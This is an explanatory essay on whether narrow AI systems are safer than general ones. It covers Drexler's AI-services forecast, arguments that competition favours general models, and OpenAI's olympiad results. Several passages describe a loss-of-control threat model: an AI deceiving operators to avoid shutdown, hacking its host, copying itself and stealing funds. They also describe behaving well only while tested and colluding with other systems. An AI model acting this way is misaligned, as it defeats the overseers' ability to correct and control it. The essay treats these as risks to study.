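# Keeping AI systems narrow: why limits on generality might matter for safety, and whether competition erodes them

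## What narrow and general mean, and why the difference may matter for safety

A narrow AI system is competent only at one task or a small family of related tasks. Chess engines are narrow, and so is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's three-dimensional structure from its sequence. A general AI system is competent at many unrelated tasks, including some its makers never had in mind. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are general because the same model can draft a contract, find a bug in a program and explain a blood test result. For most of the field's history, every AI system in practical use was narrow. The largest AI companies now concentrate on general systems, and increasingly on agents, which take actions as well as answer questions.

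Some researchers and campaigners think this shift is a mistake for safety reasons. They argue that AI is easier to control when each system does a bounded set of things, and that the danger lies in systems that combine high capability, autonomy and breadth across many fields. Two common replies are that competition will push developers to add general reasoning, the ability to work through unfamiliar problems in many fields, to any system that starts out narrow, and that generality is the wrong thing to limit. Nobody can test either claim until "narrow" and "general" are reasonably well defined.

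### How broad is general?

Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, an essay arguing against building smarter-than-human general AI, distinguishes narrow from general systems by how they are trained. Developers train a narrow system for a particular job and must retrain it for another, while a general-purpose system can do jobs outside its training and learn new ones while it runs. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2023), in *Generative AI vs. AGI*, suggests a more practical test. A system is narrow if, after a small change to its context or job, a person has to reprogram or reconfigure it before it works as well as it did. For example, programmers would have to modify a chess engine for a board nine squares wide, whereas a chatbot given the new rules will keep playing, perhaps badly. Goertzel also thinks that no real system can be unlimited in its generality, since every system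 has finite resources, and that humans are probably well short of the maximum.

Generality comes in degrees and is distinct from skill. The best-known chart of the two is in a Google DeepMind paper, *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, loosely an AI as broadly capable as a person. The chart is a grid whose rows measure performance against people. Level 0 is no AI, and level 1, "emerging", equals or slightly beats an unskilled person. Levels 2 to 4, "competent", "expert" and "virtuoso", reach the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults. Level 5, "superhuman", outperforms everyone. The columns are narrow, for a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, and general, for a wide range of non-physical tasks that includes learning new skills.

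A system can score high on one measure and low on the other. AlphaGo, which beat the world's best players at the board game Go but could do nothing else, is a virtuoso in the narrow column. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, was mediocre at a wide range of tasks and went into the general column at level 1, as The Decoder reported. Models have improved a lot since then.

Breadth also depends on the performance standard, so calling a system general is incomplete without saying how well it must perform. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes Morris and colleagues' definition of generality as "the range of tasks for which an AI system reaches a target performance threshold". A 2023 chatbot was very broad by the standard of an unskilled person, but it matched the top tenth of professionals on a few tasks at most.

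The grid's weakness is that its breadth axis has only two positions. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) object to this in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* and propose five levels of generality. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), these levels depend on the number and diversity of tasks an agent has mastered. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adds a "broad" column between the original two. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) replaces categories with a score from 0% to 100%, based on separate tests of abilities such as general knowledge. This variety shows that there is no accepted measure of generality. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the DeepMind grid, argues that existing efforts neither cover the full breadth of human cognition nor compare machines with people rigorously enough.

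Some systems are hard to classify as narrow or general. Aguirre lists MuZero, a DeepMind program known mainly for playing games, among general-purpose systems and the voice assistants Siri and Alexa among narrow ones. Many readers would do the reverse. He acknowledges that his categories are points along continuous spectra. That is fine for an essay but more awkward for a law or a company policy, which has to draw a line on a scale that nobody has calibrated.

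### Autonomy, generality, intelligence

Besides breadth and skill, a system's autonomy, meaning how far it acts without a person approving each step, matters a good deal for safety. Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, reinterprets AGI as standing for autonomy, generality and intelligence, where intelligence means competence at cognitive tasks. Each is a matter of degree, and systems that score high on one or two are already common. He is concerned about systems that score high on all three, and the legal limits he proposes target them. In March 2025 he described that combination as unique to humans.

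| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Low: it returns a structure when someone submits a sequence | Low | Very high in one field |
| Robotic lawn mower | High | Low | Low |
| A future self-driving car that outdrives every human | High | Low | High at driving |
| Frontier agent of 2026: one of the most capable language models, with tools for browsing, running programs and editing files | Moderate to high, depending on its operator | High | High in many fields, though uneven |

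The mower works all afternoon without supervision, and nobody fears losing control of it, because it can only mow. The car could kill people if it failed, and its makers would have to answer for that. But the risk that humanity loses control of it is negligible, solely because the car is too narrow to turn its skill at driving into money, influence or copies of itself.

The agent also differs from the other three systems in that its autonomy is partly a setting. An operator can require approval for every command or let the same model run unattended for hours. A system can also become an agent without its developer intending it. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that a user can turn a system that only answers questions into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next, carrying out the answer and reporting the result. Low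 autonomy is therefore a rather fragile protection when a system is already broad and capable. Low generality is harder to undo from outside, since the same loop will not enable AlphaFold to negotiate a contract unless someone connects it to a general model.

Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, and his co-authors use a different set of three properties: affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness and intelligence. They argue that eliminating any one of them would remove most of the risk of losing control. They treat narrowness as one way to restrict intelligence, but they would rather remove goal-directedness, and they propose a system with broad knowledge that estimates probabilities and pursues no goals. If this can work, AI could be made safe without limiting its generality. Their proposal is still a research plan, while narrow systems are already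 in use.

### Why a narrow system should be easier to control

Loss of control means a situation in which AI systems act outside human control and people have no clear way to regain it. The safety argument for narrow systems starts from what it would take to bring that about, and runs roughly like this:

1. Training sometimes produces a system whose goals differ from what its developers intended.
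2. To get free of its operators and stay free, such a system needs several skills together: planning over a long period, deception, hacking, persuasion, and the ability to acquire money and computers.
3. A narrow system has few of these skills or none, however good it is at its own task.
4. A system with few skills is also easier to predict, test and correct, so its developers stand a better chance of finding the fault in step 1 before it matters.

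Bengio and colleagues explain the second step. Deception would give the system more time, since operators who learned of a dangerous goal would switch it off. Hacking would let it seize the computer it runs on, copy itself to other computers and steal funds, for example from cryptocurrency wallets. Until robots are as dexterous and as common as people, it would also need to persuade or pay people to do physical work and keep it supplied with power and hardware. It would need long-term planning to coordinate these skills, but it could not carry out a plan without being able to hack or persuade.

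They concede that nobody can foresee the actual route, just as nobody can foresee the moves a chess engine will use to win. The list of skills is therefore an informed guess, but the argument depends only on the weaker claim that any route would require many kinds of competence at once. Still, it rests on reasoning about what escape would require, not on experiments comparing narrow systems with general ones.

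There are at least good examples for the third step. Narrow systems predict protein structures, play chess and detect cancer in medical images, sometimes better than the strongest general models. Bengio and colleagues think such systems are unlikely to have the general knowledge needed to escape control. To build more of them, they suggest that a safe general system that pursues no goals could write training data in one chosen field, and developers could then train a narrow system on that data alone. They argue that if the field leaves out persuasion and hacking, the resulting system cannot escape control by itself, even if it is superhuman at its own work. But several narrow agents with complementary skills might collude, and a narrow system might conceivably find a way to make more capable versions of itself.

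The fourth step is about predictability. Aguirre points out that people often can't predict the results of ordinary software, but they can predict its scope. A top chess program finds moves that no human would have found, but they are always chess moves. He regards narrow AI as similar. With a general system, the scope is uncertain too, because training on text from every kind of human activity produces abilities that nobody planned.

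A system's scope affects how thoroughly it can be tested. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) divides the safety task into getting a system to behave well on some set of inputs and keeping it away from inputs outside that set. Both are manageable for a protein predictor, whose inputs are amino acid sequences that testers can sample, but harder for a chatbot, because users can type anything. Carlsmith also worries that a system which understands its own situation well enough may recognise a test and behave better during it than afterwards. A system with no model of its developers cannot do that. He adds that a weaker system has less to gain from deceiving or overpowering people, because it would struggle to take and keep power.

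### Carlsmith on specialisation

Carlsmith gives the most complete short argument for specialised systems, and also raises most of the objections to it. He notes that developers could automate everything by building a separate system for each kind of work, although people who write about AI risk tend to picture one system that can do everything. His example is a system skilled at a particular kind of scientific research but unskilled at hacking, social persuasion, investing and military strategy. He writes that it "seems much less dangerous" than a general one and about as useful for curing cancer.

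Unlike AlphaFold, the systems in Carlsmith's analysis make plans in pursuit of objectives and understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans. He thinks narrowness would help even with such a system, because it could understand why power would be useful without being very good at gaining it.

Specialising also has ordinary economic advantages. Makers can tune a specialised tool more heavily for its function, which is why the torch and camera in a phone are worse than the best torches and cameras. People carry the phone anyway, and Carlsmith uses it to illustrate an advantage of generality, that one device is cheaper to make and store than many separate ones. General systems also cope better when the job changes. A factory that redesigns its product would rather not buy new robots. General systems also need less coordination, just as one personal assistant is easier to deal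 with than four who handle email, diary, travel and research separately. Employers pay well for broadly able people, such as chief executives and military generals, which suggests that breadth is useful in many jobs.

Two of Carlsmith's caveats bear directly on safety. The first is that a set of specialised systems, if coordinated well enough, may behave like one general agent, and the protection is then lost even though each system is still narrow. The second is that developers sometimes make specialised systems by adapting general ones. Carlsmith cites GPT-3, which OpenAI trained to predict text of all kinds and which developers then adapted to jobs such as coding by fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen set of data). For some work there may be no other way, because data on, say, how to design a good railway system is too scarce to learn from alone. A model adapted like this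 may keep much of its breadth, so calling it specialised doesn't reliably show whether the third step of the argument applies.

His last and most damaging caveat is that some single skills are dangerous on their own. A system that is very good at breaking into computers and copying itself could spread widely. One skilled in biology could design a new virus, one in charge of automated weapons could use them, and one good at manipulation could swing an election. The hacking case is a counterexample to the idea that escape always takes a wide range of abilities, since computer worms spread beyond their creators' control with practically no intelligence. People have generally managed to contain worms, partly because worms do not plan ways to avoid removal, and a system that did would need more than one skill. Even so, these cases limit the argument, which supports building narrow systems only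 in fields remote from hacking, persuasion and weapons.

### When a task only sounds narrow

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, say that a very capable model would not be narrow even if its company allowed it only to talk, with no robots or laboratory. They make this argument in *What if AI companies only deploy their AIs for non-dangerous actions?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Senior people in the industry had suggested to them that a persuasive AI might talk the world's politicians into banning dangerous AI development. But to change a wary politician's mind, a system has to model how people think, try out possible reactions and steer towards a rare outcome. Chatbots had to become general in a way that chess engines never did, because conversation touches on almost everything.

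The system would also be able to use such abilities for tasks other than talking. Yudkowsky and Soares compare it to a system that learns to drive red cars and, unsurprisingly, can also drive blue ones. Aguirre similarly argues that training language models in general produces broad systems, because predicting text well takes so many abilities. Some people call these models narrow because developers train them to do one thing, predict the next piece of text.

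This clearly applies to tasks where success depends on understanding people or handling unpredictable situations, such as persuasion, running a company or working as someone's assistant. It does not apply to AlphaFold or a chess engine. Their inputs come in a fixed format, success is clearly defined, and they reached superhuman performance without learning to do anything else. A rough check is to ask what a person would need to know to do the job. A chess player needs to know only chess, while a politician needs most of what adults know.

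Scientific research falls between these poles, which complicates Carlsmith's cancer example. Detecting tumours in scans is a narrow task that existing systems can do. Directing a cancer research programme is broader, because it involves reading the literature, choosing which experiments to fund, noticing when a colleague's result looks wrong and writing up the findings. A system that could do all this would have general reasoning even if nobody had taught it to invest or hack, and that reasoning would make it easier to teach those skills. The example works for the parts of cancer research that people can hand over as well-defined problems, but extending it to the whole programme assumes a separation between scientific skill and general skill that may not exist.

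Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that narrow systems tend not to matter much. When computers passed humans at chess in the 1990s, the economy barely changed, and ChatGPT, rather than IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, made people expect a great economic change. They have looked for a narrow plan that would still stop other developers from building a dangerous superintelligence, and have found none. They discuss an AI that only outputs mathematical proofs for an automatic checker, which they consider safe enough in principle, but nobody has named a theorem whose proof would prevent the next company from building something worse. This is a high bar, since a protein predictor that speeds up drug discovery is worth having even if it doesn't change what rival laboratories do. But the argument does establish that narrow systems are no defence against general ones built elsewhere.

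### Limits on ability and limits on permission

A developer can make a system do less by limiting either its capability or its scope. A capability limit restricts what the system is able to do, through its data, training or size. A scope limit leaves the ability in place but restricts its use through instructions, filters, permissions or access rules. For example, a model trained on no texts about computer intrusion has a capability limit, while a model with thorough knowledge of the subject and instructions to refuse questions about it has a scope limit. Users may not notice a difference between the two for a long time.

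Carlsmith also distinguishes controlling a system's capabilities from controlling its circumstances, which include the options it has. Without an internet connection, for example, a system can't do certain kinds of hacking, however much it knows. He uses a contractor called Bob to show the weakness of relying on limited options. An employer can safely hire Bob without sharing all of his aims, provided that Bob can't access the company's bank account. But if Bob were a much better hacker, he might find a way in while the employer still believed the account was secure. A scope limit holds only as long as the people enforcing it stay ahead of the abilities it is meant to contain, so it needs strengthening as models improve.

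The third step in the safety argument concerns capability limits. A general model behind a set of permissions still has the skills to escape, so people's safety depends on how well those permissions hold. Claims that a company has made a general model "narrow" by restricting its uses therefore call for caution. Scope limits are still worth considering because they are easy to apply and adjust, and can be added to a system that is already narrow. Bengio and colleagues recommend combining the two kinds of limit. For example, a system that drives cars could know only about driving and, as a separate limit, have access only to the car's controls.

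The argument for narrowness is much weaker for misuse, in which a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. A system that has escaped human control must supply every skill itself, so a missing one may stop it, but a person misusing a system can supply the skills it lacks. Someone who wants to release a pathogen can do the planning, buy the equipment and lie to the suppliers. They may lack only one piece of expertise, which a narrow system might provide, as some specialised biology models could. Carlsmith's virus designer is therefore more worrying once a person is directing it. Bengio and colleagues accept that the system they propose, which would have no goals and no means of acting, could still help a user to design a bioweapon or write election propaganda.

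Capability limits help against misuse when they remove the specific dangerous ability. A broad model that knows nothing useful about pathogens would help a would-be attacker less than a narrow model that specializes in them. The risk of misuse therefore depends much more on which tasks a system can do than on how many.

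## Drexler's forecast of specialised AI services, and the argument that competition favours general systems

Narrow systems can replace general ones only if, between them, they can do the same work at a similar cost. The most detailed forecast that they could came from K. Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that AI would more naturally continue as a growing collection of separate services, such as translation, image recognition and search. He expected the collection eventually to cover every task that people want done, without any one system that could do them all. Many writers on AI risk instead pictured advanced AI as a single agent that improves itself until it outperforms people at everything.

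If Drexler was right, developers have little practical reason to build general systems, and they can get the safety benefits of narrow ones while giving up almost nothing. The main objection is that competition favours systems with broader abilities.

### General ability without a general system

Drexler used "service" to mean a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. Many services are bounded, such as translating a text, which is finished once the system returns the translation. Drexler called the full collection of services "comprehensive AI services".

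A fixed set of narrow systems couldn't meet new needs, so Drexler treats building new services as another service. Suppose a hospital wants to predict which patients will miss their appointments. One system discusses the request and turns it into a specification, another chooses a design and trains it, another tests the result, and others monitor it in use and upgrade it. The hospital receives a system that can only predict missed appointments. The systems that built it are specialised too, since a program that searches for good network designs doesn't need the ability to converse with hospital managers.

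The scheme relies on separating learning from competence. People call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for what he can already do. The two are hard to separate in humans, but AI developers routinely train a system and then release a fixed version that learns nothing further. The ability to learn anything can therefore belong to the development process as a whole, without any single product needing it.

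Drexler argues that AI can take over this process. If progress in AI allows developers to automate any human task bit by bit, and AI research consists of human tasks, then they can automate AI research bit by bit. By 2019, programs were already searching for better network designs and training settings, although people still decided where to search.

Each request also has to reach the right service. Drexler suggested imagining a map of all possible tasks, with similar tasks close together. Each service covers a patch of the map and receives the requests that fall within it, and gaps represent services that nobody has built yet. He thought a system could actually use such a map to direct requests, because neural networks already represent words, images and products as lists of numbers that are similar for similar things. One of his examples is a translation system in which a managing component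 passes each fragment of a sentence to a few of several thousand small networks. These networks all had the same design but came to specialise in different aspects of the text during training.

A well-coordinated collection of specialised services would look like a single general system to a client, and Carlsmith worried that it might also behave like one. Drexler argues that services with different tasks, often competing with each other, need not form a system with a goal of its own. But he accepts that agent-like behaviour could emerge from their interactions, and says the conditions for avoiding it need more study.

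A set of narrow services might also become general through the component that coordinates them. In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, a sympathetic response to the report, the economist Robin Hanson quotes a critic who points out that combining modules to do an unfamiliar task is hard and takes a broad understanding of the world. A coordinator that can plan any project and assign the parts would be a general system by most definitions, even if it did none of the work itself.

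### Why specialisation was supposed to pay

Drexler's economic case starts from the division of labour. A chemical company employs chemists, accountants and engineers, who train separately because their subjects have little in common, and merging their daily work would gain nothing. He expected machine learning to follow the same pattern. He wrote that "generality is a challenge, not a default," and expected diminishing returns for anyone who tried to make one system cover all human knowledge.

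He also thought that competition would make systems narrower. A developer who optimises a translation service for quality and cost will remove anything that doesn't help it translate, because unused abilities take up computing time and memory. Stronger optimisation narrows a system further, and he wrote that well-optimised components "will have no spare time to daydream about world domination". Separate services also let developers reuse a tested vision component in several products and pool experience from many copies of a system, as when a fleet of cars sends back data from millions of miles a day.

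This was a testable claim about costs, based on the assumption that each service bears the cost of its own unneeded abilities. If thousands of services could share the cost of training one broad model, using that model might be cheaper than building a system without the extra abilities.

### Why he expected it to be safer

Drexler makes the usual safety argument for narrow systems and adds that developers control what information goes into each component. A system may infer things that nobody told it, but only within limits. No system could, for example, work out the contents of a typical Wikipedia article from physics alone. Because the released version doesn't change, testers can examine exactly what customers will use.

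Having many systems has other advantages. One can propose a design while others, built separately, look for flaws in it. Overseers can also watch which services a system calls on. In Drexler's example, a system that organises food production would normally use services for preparing and delivering food, but a request to a service for synthesising nerve toxins should trigger a warning.

However, a bounded service in Drexler's sense can have broad knowledge. He thought a translation system might benefit from deep knowledge of psychology, history, chemistry and engineering, and would still be safe because training would reward it only for translating. This is a weaker limit than AlphaFold's complete lack of knowledge about persuasion, since the translator might have a great deal of that knowledge and only lack practice in using it.

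Drexler did not think a world of AI services would be safe in every respect. People could use the services to do harm, to make addictive or deceptive products, or to build the general agents he considered unnecessary. He thought such agents would probably appear unless someone actively prevented it, because many people want to create them for their own sake, but he denied that they would be much more useful than the services.

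### Branwen's case for agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen argues that "tool" AIs, which only give advice, will lose out to "agent" AIs, which act. Google Maps is a tool when it suggests a route and leaves the driving to a person. Some people had proposed keeping advanced AI as a tool for safety. Branwen thinks this arrangement would be unstable, for economic reasons and because agents learn better.

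The economic argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. As engineers speed up one part of a process, the other parts take up a growing share of the total time, so further improvements to that part help less. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading decision, even infinitely fast software can only double the speed of the decision. People also become a source of errors. In "advanced chess", where players use chess programs during the game, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly chose among moves that the program suggested. By about 2007, wins increasingly came from human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick.

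Drexler accepts part of this, expecting people to hand over control where speed decides the outcome, as in missile defence and financial trading. But he argues that strategic plans take months or years, and that a system able to make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, so leaders lose little by choosing for themselves. Branwen is less confident that human control will last. He cites signs that the American military's heavy use of drones was slowly reducing human oversight of them to a formality. Peter McCluskey, another reviewer Hanson quotes, couldn't think of a realistic case where the delay from human checking would create a strong incentive to use an agent, though cancer research came close enough to unsettle him.

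Branwen argues that a system improves faster if it can choose what to learn from, how long to work on a hard problem and which experiment to try next. AlphaGo, for example, first learned to predict the moves in human games, which made it about as good as a professional. It became superhuman by playing against itself and exploring positions that no human game contained. Branwen also argues that an agent should do at least as well as a tool, given enough data to learn when acting helps, because it can always refrain from acting.

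### Which parts apply to generality

Both arguments are about autonomy, and an autonomous system can be narrow. AlphaGo, for example, learned by acting but only played Go. The learning argument therefore gives little support to generality without the further claim that learning about one field improves performance in others. Branwen's abstract point is also weaker when applied to breadth. A general system can confine itself to one task, but that doesn't make it as accurate as a specialised one, and it may cost more to run because it keeps all its other abilities.

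The economic argument carries over better, because the slow step can be any work that the available tools cannot do. Amdahl's law gives the overall speed-up as 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s), where p is the share of the job that gets faster and s is how many times faster it gets. Suppose a job takes a person 10 hours. If narrow tools do 6 hours of that work ten times faster and people still do the other 4, the job takes 0.6 + 4 = 4.6 hours, which is 2.2 times faster. If a general system matches the tools and also does the other 4 hours of work five times faster, the job takes 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4 hours, which is 7.1 times faster.

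Better narrow tools can't close this gap, because even if they worked instantly, the remaining 4 hours would limit the speed-up to a factor of 2.5. The general system could be much slower than the tools at their own tasks and still finish the whole job sooner. If it did the 6 hours' worth of work only twice as fast as a person, the job would take 3.8 hours, compared with 4.6 using the narrow tools.

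How much of this advantage comes from generality depends on what people were doing in those 4 hours. Suppose they spent 3 hours on miscellaneous work, such as answering an unusual email or reconciling the outputs of two tools, and 1 hour approving results. A general system that does the miscellaneous work but leaves approval to a person takes 0.6 + 0.6 + 1 = 2.2 hours, while narrow tools that nobody checks take 0.6 + 3 = 3.6 hours, so breadth saves more time than autonomy. If people instead spent 3 hours on approval and 1 on miscellaneous work, the supervised general system would take 3.8 hours and the unchecked narrow tools 1.6, so autonomy would save more.

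Even the miscellaneous work doesn't strictly require a general system. If developers built enough extra narrow tools to do the last 4 hours' worth five times faster, the job would also take 1.4 hours. Branwen quotes a passage from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) on why they might not. Bostrom argues that a modern economy has too many different tasks to write special software for each, and that some tasks would change and new ones would appear before the work was finished. Drexler's answer is a service that builds other services. So their disagreement is about whether it is cheaper and quicker to build a new narrow system for a new task or to give the task to a general one.

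The critics in Hanson's essay expect general systems to outcompete specialised ones. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, observes that in computer vision, and then in language, systems trained as a single whole have tended to outperform systems that engineers assemble from separate parts. He thinks services will come first but a unified agent will eventually outperform them at most tasks. Another critic argues that if many services need the same faculties, merging them would be more efficient.

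Hanson disagrees, because people have long made similar predictions about companies. Marx and Engels expected capitalism to end in a few giant firms, but most scholars now doubt that this would happen even without regulation. Firms tend to do work themselves if it needs close coordination with their main decisions or is hard to specify in a contract, and buy in the rest. By analogy, translation could remain a separate service because it is easy to specify, while running a research project might favour a single system. The analogy helps predict which tasks will stay separate, but it leaves out a difference in costs. A firm must pay another salary for each extra chemist, whereas a developer who has trained a model in chemistry can copy it into every product for almost nothing.

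### Two firms and a choice

Competition can push firms towards general systems even when they would all do better without them. Suppose two firms sell AI to the same customers, and each must decide whether to keep its systems narrow or make them general. The table gives their profits in invented units, with firm A's first.

| | Firm B stays narrow | Firm B goes general |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A stays narrow** | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
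| **Firm A goes general** | 5, 1 | 2, 2 |

If firm B stays narrow, firm A earns 5 by going general and 3 by staying narrow. If B goes general, A earns 2 by going general and 1 by staying narrow. A earns more by going general in both cases, and so does B. Both therefore go general and earn 2 each, although they would have earned 3 each if both had stayed narrow. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to stay narrow doesn't solve it, because each firm gains by breaking the promise whatever the other does.

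The risk of an accident can keep both firms narrow if its expected cost is high enough. Suppose a firm that goes general has a 10% chance of an accident that would cost it 25 units, for an expected cost of 2.5. Going general then earns it 2.5 if its rival is narrow, compared with 3 for staying narrow, and −0.5 if its rival is general, compared with 1. Each firm does better by staying narrow whatever the other does, so neither has to trust the other. This holds for any expected cost above 2, the most a firm can gain by switching before that cost is subtracted. If the expected cost is below 1, both firms still go general. If it is between 1 and 2, one firm goes general and the other stays narrow, because a second general firm would earn less than it would by staying narrow.

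The cost deters a firm from building a general system only if the firm itself has to pay it. An accident that harms outsiders who can't claim compensation doesn't affect the firm's decision. The cost also has to apply to both firms. If A faces the cost of 2.5 and B, perhaps in another country, faces none, B builds a general system and A is left with 1.

The game is based on the assumption that a general product wins customers from a narrow one. If a firm that went general alone earned 2 instead of 5, neither of two narrow firms would have a reason to switch. Whether a general product does win customers is an empirical question, and the answer may vary by industry.

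### What foundation models changed

OpenAI published GPT-2, an early large language model, a month after Drexler's report appeared. Over the next few years, developers came to build a large share of AI services on foundation models, which are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. The same model can translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. A company may need only some fine-tuning or a page of written instructions to turn it into a separate product.

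Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI forecasting, argued in 2023 that this was the main thing missing from Drexler's account. He had understood the report to describe developers training a new model from scratch for each task, beginning with the tasks that are cheapest to automate. That might have made sense when training was cheap, but it is very wasteful when a model needs something like 10^25 FLOP of training to perform adequately. In Barnett's hypothetical example, automating any one task from scratch costs $1 trillion, while a general model costs $999 billion to build and $1 billion to adapt to each task. The two approaches cost the same for a single task, but for a hundred tasks, separate systems cost $100 trillion and the general model about $1.1 trillion.

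Barnett concluded from this that automation could arrive quite suddenly, because a developer that has paid for a general model can soon apply it to almost everything. He thought only a few firms could afford to compete at the frontier. Most AI systems would descend from a handful of base models and might inherit their flaws, although having so few developers would make the industry easier to control. He expected some specialisation to survive because general models cost more to run. A company might shrink a model that only has to translate, but it would be unlikely to shrink one that acts as a chief executive. He allowed that the core of Drexler's model might still be right.

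Drexler reassessed the report in the same year. He conceded that language models had developed in ways he hadn't anticipated, and that a single system could have a wide range of abilities. This weakened his argument that general agents would be more complicated to build than services, though he didn't think it settled the matter. He also conceded that general agents might be easier to develop than he had thought, and that someone would probably develop them. But he thought it was still broadly accurate to describe AI as a set of services. Developers were using fine-tuning and instructions to give general models specific tasks, which made them cheaper and more reliable, and he expected the best services to combine several models. He knew of no persuasive argument that one powerful, unified agent would be more valuable than an equally capable combination of task-focused ones.

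The revised account describes the market fairly well, since companies do sell general models as thousands of focused products. The safety argument holds up less well. In 2019, Drexler expected a translation service to lack unrelated skills because optimisation would have removed them. A translation service built from a general model and a page of instructions still has those skills, and only its scope is limited. Fine-tuning may not remove them either, as with Carlsmith's example of GPT-3. Many of today's services therefore seem narrow to customers but still have unrelated skills.

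Drexler's view that general agents offer little extra value has also not persuaded the largest AI companies, which are now building them. He could still be right about their value, because the two-firm game shows that companies may all choose something that leaves them worse off.

### Three causes with the same result

Suppose a company replaces ten specialised models with one general model. It may have switched because the general model works better, because one model is cheaper to maintain than ten, or because a rival had switched and the company feared losing customers. Only the third reason is the kind of competitive pressure that worries advocates of narrow AI, and we can't tell from the switch alone which reason applied. In the game, for example, if two general firms earned 4 each instead of 2, both would still go general, but they would be glad to have done so.

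The right policy depends on why developers are moving to general models. If general models work better, limiting generality leaves users with worse systems, and the safety benefit has to justify that loss. If general models are easier to maintain, cheaper ways of building narrow systems could reverse the trend. If competitors are forcing each other to switch, a rule that binds all of them could leave every firm better off.

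Researchers can test whether general models work better by comparing a general and a specialised model on the same task, with similar budgets and equally good data. Both models should be recent, since a new general model will often beat an old specialised one simply because it is newer and larger. Researchers can also study organisations without competitors. If a public weather service or a monopoly switches to a general model and its results improve, quality is a more likely reason for the switch than rivalry.

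If companies choose general models because they are easier to maintain, those models may be no better at any single task, or even slightly worse. Companies with hundreds of small tasks should switch first, while a company that performs one task a billion times a day should keep a specialised model, because at that volume running costs matter more than engineers' time. Accounts that separate the costs of training, maintenance and running would help to test this explanation. A fall in the price of building narrow systems, which Drexler expected automated development to bring about, would also help. If companies then went back to separate models, maintenance was probably why they had chosen general ones.

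If pressure from rivals drives companies to adopt general systems, they should switch soon after a competitor's launch, sometimes before their own tests show any benefit, and companies with protected markets should lag behind. Internal documents might show that managers expected lower profits or less reliable products but went ahead anyway. Support for a binding industry-wide rule would be further evidence, since a firm caught in the two-firm game should welcome one. Public statements are much weaker evidence, because a company that wants to build general systems for other reasons can blame its rivals.

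## Programming, mathematics and medical exams: general models against specialised ones

Contests and exams are good for comparing general and specialised systems because every entrant faces the same problems and marking. In programming and mathematics, the leading companies first did well with specialised systems and then, within about a year, got higher scores from more general ones. The results in medicine are mixed. Nearly all the specialised systems in these comparisons are themselves language models with extra training or extra software around them. The comparisons are therefore much better evidence about whether specialising is worth the effort than about whether a truly narrow system could do the same work.

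### Two OpenAI systems at the informatics olympiad

OpenAI's Codex, from 2021, was an early language model specialised for code. It wrote Python programs well and powered GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers. Google DeepMind's AlphaCode systems then attempted programming contest problems. They generated up to a million candidate programs for each problem and used a hand-built procedure to choose ten to submit.

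In 2024 OpenAI took a more general approach with o1, a model it trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) to reason at length before answering. It then made a specialised version, o1-ioi, for that year's International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. The next general model, o3, had no strategy designed for the contest. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares o1-ioi and o3 on the same six problems.

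To specialise o1 for the contest, OpenAI first gave it further reinforcement learning on hard programming problems. Its engineers then designed a strategy around the scoring rules, which award points separately for each problem's subtasks and allow 50 submissions per problem. They had o1-ioi write 10,000 programs for every subtask, along with programs to generate test inputs. Their software grouped programs that gave identical outputs on all the test inputs, ranked the groups, and submitted the best program from the best group, starting with the hardest subtasks. The ranking used a learned score and penalties for failed tests, and the engineers tuned the penalties on problems from earlier years.

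| System | How it chose submissions | Submissions allowed per problem | Score out of 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi | At random | 50 | 156 |
| o1-ioi, live at the contest | Hand-built strategy | 50 | 213 |
| o1-ioi | No selection | 10,000 | 362.14 |
| o3, tested afterwards | The 50 programs that took the most computation | 50 | 395.64 |

o1-ioi's live score put it in the middle of the field, below the roughly 360 points needed for a gold medal. It had written enough good programs to win gold, but its hand-built selection strategy could not pick them out within 50 submissions. o3 passed the gold threshold after generating only about 1,000 programs per problem. When an answer was hard to check, o3 often wrote a second program that was slow but simple, and compared the outputs of the two. It had learned this technique during training, and the technique was much like one that engineers had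 built for o1-ioi.

OpenAI's researchers conclude that such learned techniques were a "more than adequate replacement" for the hand-built pipeline. Ratings on Codeforces, a website that hosts programming contests, support this conclusion. The original o1 had a rating of 1673. Extra training on code raised it to 1807, and the full contest strategy raised it to 2214. An early version of o3 reached 2724 without the strategy.

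But o3 was also a newer model with far more training, and the version tested on the olympiad problems was trained on more recent data. The comparison shows that one round of general progress improved performance more than the engineers' work on a single contest did. It doesn't show whether an equally specialised version of o3 would have done even better.

### Specialising newer models

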